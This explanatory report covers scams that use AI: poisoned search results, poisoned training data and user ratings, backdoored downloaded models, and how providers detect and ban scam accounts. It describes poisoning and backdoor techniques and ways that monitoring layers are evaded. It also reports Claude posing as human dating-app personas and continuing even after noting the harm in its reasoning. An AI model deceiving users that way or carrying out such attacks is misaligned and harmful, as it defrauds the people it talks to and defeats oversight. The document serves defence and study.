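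The problem persisted in late 2026. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI answers sent people to fake call centers for airlines, travel platforms and banks. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that numbers for such call centers have cost travelers thousands of dollars.

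Scammers can plant false identities as well as false phone numbers. In *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*, Prada (2026) reports US prosecutors' claim that a romance scammer flooded the web with false claims that Google's AI later repeated as fact. The alleged scam took $1.3 million, though it is unclear how much of that depended on the AI answers.

These are individual cases, so they do not show how often AI answers contain scam numbers. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tested how often AI models give wrong phone numbers (*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*), but a wrong number is not necessarily a scam. It may be out of date or belong to a different office.

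### The hot dog experiment

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily one person could change AI answers. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website, which ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that does not exist. In less than 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

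Although the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the experiment in a blog post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), the systems almost certainly looked the article up rather than learning it in training. A provider does not collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day. Hardly anyone else had written about journalists eating hot dogs, so the article had little competition. Changing the phone number that AI answers give for a major bank would probably be much harder.

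A provider can usually identify the source of a bad answer in three steps:

1. Check the log to see which pages the system retrieved, and whether the false detail appears in them.
2. Ask the same question several times with web search turned off. If the detail disappears, the system probably looked it up.
3. If the detail remains, search the training data for it. If it is not there, the model probably guessed.

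A page can be in both the search index and the training data, so a provider that finds it in one should check the other.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect if the model learned the false detail | Effect if the system looks it up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Keeps it out of the next model | None | Misses scam sites that nobody has reported |
| Check each link and number before display | Blocks the answer, though the model is unchanged | Blocks the answer | Depends on current blocklists and business records |
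| Delist or delete the page | None on a model that has already learned it | Removes the source once the index updates | Scammers can publish the same detail elsewhere |
| Shut down the scam site or phone line | The model may still give it, but it no longer works | The same | Scammers can move to a new address or number |

### Checking answers before users see them

Chen and colleagues consider it necessary to check links before showing an answer, and knew of no major model that did so when they wrote. A provider could do this for phone numbers too:

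1. Extract every link and phone number from the draft answer.
2. Look up each link in current blocklists. For each phone number, find the company's verified record and compare the two.
3. Remove anything that a blocklist flags or that contradicts the record.
4. If there is no record, leave the number out and direct the user to the company's official website or app.

General safety filters are a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues ran several on the malicious programs that the seven newer models had written. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the 3,452 programs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. An NVIDIA filter caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs, even though its instructions listed scam websites as a category. A program that contacts a scam site can look the same as a legitimate one except for the address.

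Asking the model to check its own links helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search and told it to reject unsafe links, its rate on the hard test fell from 50.04% to 29.41%. Sometimes the search returned no information about a site, or no clear warning, and sometimes the model did not act on the results.

The researchers used blocklists to decide which programs were malicious, so blocklists would necessarily have caught every malicious program in the study. The real detection rate must be lower, because new scam sites take time to get onto a list. The researchers found 62 scam sites that were missing from a major blocklist, which later added them. A provider could estimate how many malicious links it misses by saving the links in a sample of answers and checking them again three months later. If blocklists flag 10 of the links on the first day and 15 three months later,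 the first check caught at most two-thirds of the malicious links.

False alarms are also possible, for instance when criminals take over a legitimate site and its owner later recovers it. If a phone number is wrongly flagged, the user has to do little more than visit the company's website, so a provider can be strict.

Perplexity, an AI search company, seems to have taken this approach. The security company Aurascape had found Perplexity giving a scam number for the airline Emirates, but when Gizmodo later asked for the number, Perplexity declined to give one and referred Gizmodo to the airline's website. Aurascape also found fake numbers on hacked government and university sites, so a provider should not accept a number just because it appears on a respected site.

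Another warning sign is a phone number that web pages list for several unrelated companies, like the one Rivlin called. Some legitimate call centers and travel agencies serve many companies, so a provider should investigate such numbers before blocking them permanently.

Two search experts interviewed by the Post, Lily Ray and Mike Blumenthal, want Google to take business details only from its databases of vetted information. In Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers*, Ray argues that Google should not show AI Overviews for searches where a wrong answer could be dangerous, such as searches for business phone numbers. Removing them from these searches would be simple and effective, but it would not help people who ask a chatbot.

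Williams (2026), in *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?*, reports that scammers have also been adding AI-generated images with fake phone numbers to companies' business listings. A checking program should therefore use only phone numbers the company has confirmed and ignore text in images. It should also record which companies have no phone line, so that the system can, for example, direct Swiggy Instamart customers to the chat.

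### Filtering the training data

To keep known scam links out of the next model, a provider can compare every page in its training data with current blocklists. It should repeat this before each training run, because the lists will have grown. If an honest page quotes a scam link to warn readers about it, the provider could remove only the link and keep the warning.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a filter has to catch most of the documents in a deliberate campaign. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents, removing 70% of them leaves 300, which was more than enough for the gibberish backdoor, while removing 90% leaves 100, which was too few. Other behaviors may need more or fewer documents, so a provider should not treat 100 as a safe limit.

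A blocklist also cannot detect a backdoor that involves no known scam address, so checks on the finished model are still necessary even if the provider filters its data carefully.

### Why delisting does not repair a trained model

Delisting can work well when a system looks up its answers. Android Authority describes a user who reported a false British Airways number in an AI Overview and noted three months later that Google had fixed the answer. Three months is a long time for a scam number to stay up, and scammers can post a new one in minutes.

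However, deleting a page does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. If the provider kept a copy in its training data, its next model can learn the same address.

Shutting down the scam site protects users more than removing pages that mention it. If a model still repeats the address, the user's program fails to connect instead of sending money or a private key. This protection ends if scammers regain control of the address, so the provider should keep it on its blocklist.

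Google can correct many of the wrong phone numbers in AI Overviews without changing the model, because most of them come from pages it looks up. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd was therefore too pessimistic when he told Security Boulevard that AI "can't unlearn bad data". Chen and colleagues also suggest using the requests and malicious programs they collected to weaken a model's link between an ordinary task and a scam address, though they did not test this.

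Until someone shows that such a repair works reliably, a provider should block the address in answers and remove it from the stored data before the next training run. It can then give the new model the same requests, with web search turned off, to check whether the model still gives the address.

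## Protecting training from poisoned ratings, datasets and downloaded models

Many chatbots let users rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a provider trains its next model on those ratings, an ordinary user can influence the answers that everybody gets. Developers also train on other people's datasets and start from other people's models, and a scammer could tamper with either before the developer's work begins.

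### How ratings enter training

Each rating gives the provider three pieces of information: the user's request, the model's answer and whether the user liked it. The provider can use ratings to train a second model that predicts what people prefer, or it can train the language model on them directly. One direct method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), works with single ratings and minimizes the average of this loss:

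$$L = 1-\sigma\bigl(f\beta\,[r-z_0]\bigr), \qquad r=\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $f$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The quantity $r$ compares the answer's probability in the model being trained with its probability before this round of training. The baseline $z_0$ measures how far the model has changed overall, $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly $r$ counts, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

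Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $z_0$ is 0. Before training, $r$ is 0 and the loss is 0.5 for every rating. If training doubles the probability of an answer, the loss falls to 0.33 for an answer with a thumbs-up and rises to 0.67 for one with a thumbs-down. Training therefore makes the answers that users liked more likely and the ones they disliked less likely.

Like the next-token loss, this formula does not measure whether an answer is true. It also does not include who rated the answer, so a scammer's thumbs-up counts as much as an honest customer's unless the provider filters the ratings first.

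### What false ratings did to a small model

In the MIT study *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether someone who can only ask questions and rate answers could teach a model something false. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Their standard training set had 2,000 items, of which 1,800 were ordinary feedback from a public collection and 200 were poisoned. The simulated attacker made requests that sometimes led the model to state a false claim, and gave a thumbs-up when it did.

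The researchers first measured what an attacker could do by writing the training data directly, which a user can't do. The resulting model chose the false claim on 97% of two-option questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Preference training can therefore change what a model presents as fact, as well as its tone.

An attacker who could only rate answers had less effect. On claims about things that do not exist, the model went from choosing the false option 5% of the time to choosing it 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker worded the requests.

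False financial news, such as a report of a sharp fall in a stock index, is closer to what an investment scammer might want to plant. False ratings raised the rate at which the model chose such claims from 34% to 80.7%. The starting rate was high because small models often make things up when asked about financial events.

Adding more honest ratings did not help much. With 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned items all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and so do not counteract this. Souly and colleagues had also found that the number of poisoned documents in pretraining mattered more than their share of the data.

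The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on a short general-knowledge test was 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attacker wrote false data directly into the training set. The score also stayed about the same when the attacker could only rate answers, so a provider that ran only this kind of test would not notice the attack.

But people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, and the effect was much weaker for open questions. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 training items were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about financial news and things that do not exist. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 items were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

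Insecure code was an exception. With the standard 200 poisoned items, 60% of the programs the model wrote contained a shortcut that leaves a connection open to interception. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to replace a fact. If so, poisoned ratings would be a poor way to plant a fake support phone number, but they might weaken a useful habit, such as warning people about advance fees.

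The training method may also matter. The researchers repeated the test about nonexistent things with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers instead of single ratings. They report an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. The effect on two-option questions looks much weaker than with KTO, although the researchers call the results comparable.

It is unclear how well the attack would work on a commercial model. GPT-5 wrote the false claims in 43% of attempts, so an attacker could get responses to rate, but the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. The risk depends on how many ratings reach training, how many can come from one account, and whether the provider trains on them directly.

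### Datasets and models from other people

ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* warns that an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to a public dataset that developers trust. Developers who train on such a dataset or download a poisoned model are victims of the attack.

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft published *Trained to betray*, an analysis by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues. They warn that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can lead a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to run an attacker's code. A thief could then steal passwords or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

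Two days earlier, the company had described a backdoor that needs no training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers created it by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. These neurons had rarely been active before, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The altered model behaved normally in standard safety tests and issued the attacker's command only when a trigger appeared.

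An attacker needs access to the stored weights to make such an edit, for instance through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. A company's own models are therefore at risk, as well as the ones it downloads. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment, reported in July, in which the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model by fine-tuning it on ten examples. This took about an hour and cost less than $100. The model then regularly wrote code with a serious security flaw, even in answers to new kinds of requests. Paxton-Fear said that larger models were easier to change than smaller ones, and that the change was hard to detect.

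Other demonstrations had similar results. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used a small adapter to put a backdoor into each of five open-weight models, which otherwise behaved normally. Antipov also mentions a model built by David Kaplan of the company Origin that secretly sent the user's data through an email tool while helping with drug development. A scammer could want a model that handles invoices or customer records to do the same.

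These experiments show that poisoning a model is easy, but not that anyone would use the poisoned model. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that demonstrations based on cheap fine-tuning are unrealistic, because a model altered so crudely would be unlikely to reach production. This argument is more convincing for a large provider, which tests models heavily, than for a small business that downloads one and starts using it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026) said there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

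### Checking a downloaded model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways a downloaded model can be dangerous. The file may contain ordinary malware, which a malware scanner can look for, or the weights may contain a backdoor learned in training. A malware scanner does not detect such a backdoor, because the file contains no malicious program.

In February, Microsoft presented a scanner for learned backdoors. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* lists its four steps:

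1. Get the model to reproduce text it memorized in training, which may include poisoned examples.
2. Look for fragments that keep recurring in that text.
3. Use the fragments to reconstruct possible triggers.
4. Test how the model reacts to each one, and classify the model as clean or backdoored.

The scanner only has to run the model, so it needs no extra training. Microsoft tested it on 47 backdoored models, and it caught 36 of the 41 (88%) whose trigger always produced the same output. A scam model would probably vary its wording from one victim to the next, so the scanner could do worse on it.

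A defender who has the original model can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while malicious edits make large changes to a few neurons. Pogorelec reports that advanced AI agents found suspicious edits when the researchers asked them to look, but that reliable detection required the original weights. Microsoft recommends comparing the weights before deployment and after every update.

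That sign may not reveal backdoors like Paxton-Fear's or Mada's, because those came from fine-tuning. It is also less useful if the downloaded model is an altered version of another. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 Hugging Face models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusals. These models all differ from their originals, so a user who finds a difference still has to work out whether it goes beyond the advertised change.

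Harabor and colleagues also tried to disable backdoors in 16 models by adjusting the models' hidden states as they ran. A general method worked no better than random adjustments. A method based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. A company that suspects a backdoor should therefore replace the model instead of trying to repair it.

Some backdoors will get past all these checks. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, said in Pogorelec's article that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft therefore advises companies to limit the damage an agent can do. They can give it only the permissions it needs, run its programs in an isolated environment, restrict its internet connections and have a person approve risky actions. For example, a shop could let a downloaded model draft refunds but not send them.

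### Five steps for each round of training

A provider can take five steps to protect its training. Hillel and colleagues tested an attack but no defenses, so their study supports the first two steps only indirectly.

| Step | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many ratings count from each account | Indirect: a larger number of false ratings had more effect | An attacker can open more accounts |
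| Look for coordinated or repetitive ratings | Indirect: the poisoned ratings in the MIT study all pushed one claim | Real events also cause bursts of similar ratings |
| Record where data and models came from | Microsoft found that comparison with the original weights was necessary for reliable detection; the wider record-keeping is a proposal | A record does not show that the source was honest |
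| Ask held-out questions before each update | Partly tested: questions about the planted claims revealed them, but a general test did not | The provider has to ask about the right subject |
| Keep the means to roll back | OpenAI has withdrawn a faulty update | Later versions may carry the same fault |

### Filtering ratings

A limit on each account makes an attack more expensive. If a provider counts at most five ratings per account in each round, 100 false ratings take 20 accounts. The 5,000 that produced false answers to 16% of open questions would take 1,000. Those numbers come from small models, so they do not tell a provider what limit is safe. A scam group may also control many accounts, and for this reason the provider should compare ratings across accounts too:

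1. Group the ratings by subject and by the claim made in the rated answer.
2. For each group, count the accounts involved and compare the total with earlier rounds.
3. Flag groups in which the requests are nearly identical, or in which new accounts gave most of the thumbs-ups.
4. Leave the flagged ratings out of training until someone has checked the claim.

Suppose users normally rate about 40 answers a month that give a phone number for a certain bank. One month they rate 240, and 200 of those ratings are thumbs-ups for a number that the bank does not list. An employee can check the number with the bank in a few minutes. If the bank has just opened a new phone line, the provider can restore any ratings it had set aside.

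The provider can also check whether the claim in an answer already appeared in the user's request. If it did, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the claim is true. The provider should treat this as a warning sign but not delete the rating automatically, because people who ask for a translation or a correction also supply the text themselves.

Discarding a few hundred honest ratings by mistake does little harm to a model trained on many thousands, so the provider can filter ratings much more strictly than it can screen customers.

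### Recording where data and models came from

A useful record lets a provider find everything that came from one source and every model trained on it. The record for a rating would include the account, the date and the version of the model that gave the answer. The record for a dataset would include who contributed each example, and the record for a downloaded model would include its developer and the original model.

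The provider should also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. When a new version of a public dataset comes out, the provider can compare it with the old one and have someone read only the additions. If 300 of the 100,000 examples are new, a person can read all 300.

A matching fingerprint shows that the file is the one the developer published, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor added before publication, even by the developer.

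People in the industry disagree about how much records can achieve. Semgrep argues that models are so hard to inspect that the industry needs independent auditors to examine the training data and methods as well as the finished model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees that records and independent checks are needed, but says Semgrep worries too much about reading the weights. It calls for a verified history of each model, repeatable training, and a way to tell if someone has altered the file. Repeatable training would be the strongest of these because an outsider could check the developer's account, but repeating it for a large model would be very expensive.

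### Testing an update and undoing it

Before releasing an update, the provider should compare the old and new models' answers to the same questions, as it would for a fine-tuned model. The questions should have known answers and should not appear in the training data. To check for scam-related poisoning, they could cover companies' official phone numbers, recent financial events and requests for advance payment.

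A broad test can easily miss a false claim about one company, so the provider should write extra questions about any subject with an unusual pattern of ratings. Most of these should be open questions, because the MIT results for two-option questions differed so much from what users would have seen.

If a fault gets through, the provider needs the earlier weights, the data from each round and the training settings to undo it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Hillel and colleagues cite this as an example of the risks of learning from users' feedback. It was not an attack, but a provider could also withdraw an update trained on poisoned ratings.

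A provider that finds poisoned ratings may have to go back more than one version of its model. Suppose it updates the model every month, each time starting from the previous version, and learns in June that scammers had poisoned the March ratings to promote a false claim. The April and May versions were both trained from the March one, so they may repeat the claim. The provider would have to return to the February version, remove the false ratings and repeat three rounds of training. Until the new model is ready, the provider can block the claim in answers, as it would a known scam link.

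## Detecting scam operations from how accounts use a model

When a scammer only writes prompts, the provider has no training file or altered weights to inspect, so it must rely on who opened the account, how they paid, what they asked for and how often. Providers start with quick automatic checks on every account and end with investigators studying a few.

### Sign-up and payment

A new customer gives the provider an email address, an IP address and often a payment method before sending any prompts. Anthropic uses this metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access to its models without permission. One pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home IP addresses.

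None of these details proves fraud, since many honest people use a virtual card or a second email address. The evidence is stronger when many accounts share several details. If 40 accounts open within an hour on the same network, the provider may have found a reseller or a class of students. If all 40 also pay with cards from the same batch and send requests day and night, they are unlikely to belong to a class.

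When Anthropic detects signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. It does not accept photocopies, digital licenses or student cards, and an outside company, Persona, holds the ID and the selfie. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared their data would be used for other purposes, which Anthropic denies. An identity check makes a banned account harder to replace, because the scammer needs another person's document.

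Sign-up checks do not help when a criminal uses someone else's account. Anthropic describes data thieves who stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use the model, and used it for about three weeks. The company could have passed any identity check, so the provider would have had to notice a change in the account's activity.

### Classifiers on single exchanges

Once an account is active, classifiers score its requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude instructed or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, and several can run at once during a conversation, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) explains that they can examine an answer before or after the user receives it. A classifier can therefore stop a harmful answer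 before anyone reads it.

Classifiers work best on openly harmful requests. In 2025 Anthropic banned a user who posed as a hiring manager at real companies to get personal information from job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The user pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to make it read as if a native speaker had written it, a request that a real recruiter could also send. Anthropic says it found this and other cases by combining classifiers with methods for analyzing many conversations together.

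Classifiers may also miss scam-related translation, one of the most common tasks in scam networks. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text that broke the company's rules. Current scam classifiers may do better, since the finding concerns sexual content and classifiers from 2024.

### A network of dating apps

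The largest scam in Anthropic's September 2026 report would have been hard to detect by looking at single exchanges. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

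The targets, who were in the United States, swiped through a feed in which about three in four profiles were AI personas. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and users bought more with in-app coins. The studio also recruited real people to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media. When these workers wrote messages, a small model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. Software behind the apps generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

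Claude's system prompt read like the instructions for an ordinary role-play or companion app. It contained instructions for the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Claude answered in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona, including in some where a user had mentioned a serious illness.

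An instruction never to admit to being a machine is not enough to identify a scam, because a companion app could give the same instruction for customers who know they are talking to software and want to keep up the illusion. The dating apps were deceptive because of their advertising, which did not appear in the chats. Payments also took place elsewhere in the app. The app charged users for continuing to talk, so no persona had to ask for money.

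Even the average message counts look ordinary. Over 14 days, each persona sent an average of about 500 messages, or about 36 a day, and each person received an average of at most about 94, or fewer than seven a day. A keen human dater could easily write that many. The counts probably varied widely, since some users would have left after a few messages and others talked for hours.

The total is much more unusual. The personas sent nearly 170,000 messages a day, or about two every second. That is too many to type by hand, which is how people entered many of the requests in the Date Bait network that OpenAI banned. A successful companion app could produce just as many messages, so a high total does not establish fraud, but it gives the provider a reason to look at the customer's apps, where the deception was easier to see.

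### Summarizing what one account does

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a way to judge an account's activity as a whole. Anthropic developed it when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The method works as follows:

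1. A language model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, including what the user seemed to want and what happened.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern that cites typical exchanges.
3. The model also rates how harmful the pattern is, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions tell it to flag clearly harmful activity even if the definitions do not cover it.
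4. Staff read the most worrying reports, then check the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

The random sample is important because a model that has misread the pattern will tend to cite exchanges that fit its mistake.

Anthropic's staff compared a set of summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These figures cover only the first step. The team also compared the final harm ratings with human judgments, but Sumers and colleagues do not give the results.

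For the dating apps, the first step might produce thousands of summaries describing a flirtatious character who avoids video calls. The second could then show that one customer was running many such characters, all following the same stages. However, the studio spread its traffic over many throwaway customer accounts, so a report on any one of them would have missed most of the network. If 200 accounts had shared the 2.36 million messages equally, each would have produced about 840 a day, which is plausible for a small legitimate app.

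### Finding the same pattern across accounts

Clio, another Anthropic system, groups similar conversations from many accounts, and analysts do not have to know in advance what they are looking for. Tamkin and colleagues describe five steps:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic or the task.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
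3. A program sorts the embeddings into clusters.
4. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it.
5. The program arranges the clusters into broader groups and displays them on a map. Analysts can color the map by, for example, how often safety classifiers flagged each cluster.

The third step uses a method called k-means, which tries to make this sum as small as possible:

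$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert e_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $k$ is the number of clusters, $C_j$ is the set of conversations in cluster $j$, $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$, and $\mu_j$ is the average embedding in cluster $j$. The program starts with $k$ trial centers and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its cluster and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change.

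Clio compares meanings, so it can put two chats in the same cluster even if they share no sentences. Tamkin and colleagues report that it grouped abusive conversations that a search for matching text would have missed. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it recovered their known categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, which even a small provider could afford.

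Clio found many accounts used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated. In a case closer to the dating apps, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also flagged several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling Claude.

Clio is poor at finding rare behavior, because a handful of conversations does not form a cluster. It also can't establish what a user intends, and a run that finds nothing does not rule out misuse. Anthropic therefore did not use clusters to ban accounts automatically. The company does not say which layer first exposed the dating apps.

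### Investigators

People can examine evidence that never appears in a conversation. For the dating apps, this included the store listings, a separate web app for the hired workers, and the servers that the traffic passed through. The developers' documentation showed that they had designed the apps to get past store reviewers. Anthropic does not explain how it obtained the documentation, but some of it may have come from the Claude accounts that the studio used to build the apps.

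OpenAI also has investigators who search for scams and act on the accounts linked to them. Sometimes the scammers contact an investigator first. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write text messages and sent them in bulk to US phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups where an "investment expert" and several apparent investors discussed trading. The scammers had written every part of the conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. A request to translate a chat about investments looks harmless, but the investigator's copy showed how the scammers were using the translation.

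Administrative requests can also reveal a scam center. One center in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organize schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its finances. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A legitimate business such as a factory might also need a dormitory list, but it would not normally use the same account to write fraudulent investment offers.

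### Tips between companies

Each AI company saw only part of the dating network. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a small model from another company suggested the workers' replies and rated faces for attractiveness, and an image model made the profile pictures. The companies behind the other two models had even less reason than Anthropic to suspect a scam.

Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies. It also gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and details of how the apps evaded review, because app stores, unlike AI providers, can remove an app. OpenAI and Meta have also shared information about scammers with each other, which helped both companies investigate further and take action.

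A useful tip about a scam operation contains details the recipient can search for, such as web domains, app names and payment accounts. It rarely needs to include victims' conversations. The sender should also state how certain it is, because a mistaken tip could get an honest developer banned by several companies at once.

### Why bans do not end an operation

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the dating apps, including those of the studio's employees. But the studio still had its software, its hired workers and its users. Most of its accounts had come from Chinese proxy networks, which could supply new ones.

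Anthropic does not report whether the studio returned, but other banned operators did. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned the pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI reports that scam centers also often try to start again after a ban and change some of their behavior.

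Resellers also put unrelated customers on the same account. Anthropic found one reseller serving more than a dozen customers through a single account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Banning such an account cuts off everyone who uses it, including any honest customers, but they can all go to another reseller. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them, so that it can act against all of that organization's accounts together.

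Bans are still worthwhile because scammers who lose access to a model can't use it to keep victims talking, and replacing accounts takes time and money. A provider can measure how well its bans work by recording how long the same prompts or app names take to reappear.

### Watching a customer's fine-tuned model

A provider can apply the same layers to a model it has fine-tuned for a customer, because it runs the model and receives every request. But fine-tuning can remove some of the evidence. The dating studio put its instructions in a system prompt, where a classifier could scan them. If it had instead fine-tuned a model on the personas' chats, the model might have behaved the same way without any instructions. The provider would then need the training file to find out what the model had learned, which is a reason to keep the file, or at least a summary of it, while the model is in use.

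A fine-tuned model also usually has a clear purpose, and the provider can check whether its use matches. A furniture shop's assistant should mostly answer questions about sofas, deliveries and refunds. If a third of its conversations become flirtatious, the provider should investigate.

Suppose the shop's model had learned to ask for a false fee but passed its tests. The table shows how each layer might still catch it.

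| Layer | What it could find | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and payment | A company name or payment card that does not match the shop | The shop is real, and one employee is dishonest |
| Classifier on each exchange | An unexpected demand for payment | The demand is polite and looks like a delivery fee |
| Summary of the account's activity | Fees that appear only after complaints | There are too few complaints to affect the summary |
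| Clustering across accounts | The same demand from several customers' models | Only one shop is involved |
| Investigation | A bank account that the shop does not recognize | The owner is the fraudster |
| Tips | Reports from a bank or from the shop's customers | Someone may already have lost money |

If the assistant has 5,000 conversations a month, 100 of them about late deliveries, and it asks for the fee in 2% of those 100, it makes two fraudulent requests a month, which is too few to form a cluster. A simple program could catch both by extracting every account number from the model's answers and holding back any that the shop has not confirmed.

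OpenAI also lets customers whose apps have many users attach an optional "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by scrambling the person's username or email address, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one user without learning who that is. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can block an identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation, but it can't currently unblock one. If an organization has not supplied identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization for suspicious cybersecurity activity.

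These codes are useful when one person misuses an honest company's app. In the dating apps, though, the end users were the victims, and blocking them one by one would not have stopped the studio. A provider should therefore check whether the suspicious behavior comes from one user or appears in the model's answers to many users. It should not rely on the codes alone, because the customer supplies them.

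As with audits before release, most alerts would probably be false, so a provider should investigate before it bans anyone.

### Published figures on bans and errors

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts. The totals cover every reason for a ban, including use from unsupported countries, and the company gives no separate figure for fraud. The nearly eightfold increase may therefore have little to do with scams. Proxy services open thousands of fake accounts at a time, so bans on those could account for much of it.

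The share of appeals that succeed has also risen. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company received 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4%. In the first half of 2026, 10.6% of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have banned more accounts by mistake, or it may have judged appeals more generously.

Only 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026 were overturned, but that is not the error rate, because many people who wrongly lose an account never appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably well below that, because someone with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal.

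Handling appeals properly takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes a process in which banned users log in and fill out a form, after which staff can investigate. In early 2026 there were about 2,200 appeals a day. If each took ten minutes, they would require nearly 370 hours of work every day.

OpenAI discloses less about its bans. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection, human review and appeals, but gives no figures for them. Its *Trust & transparency* does give counts for government data requests and child-safety reports.

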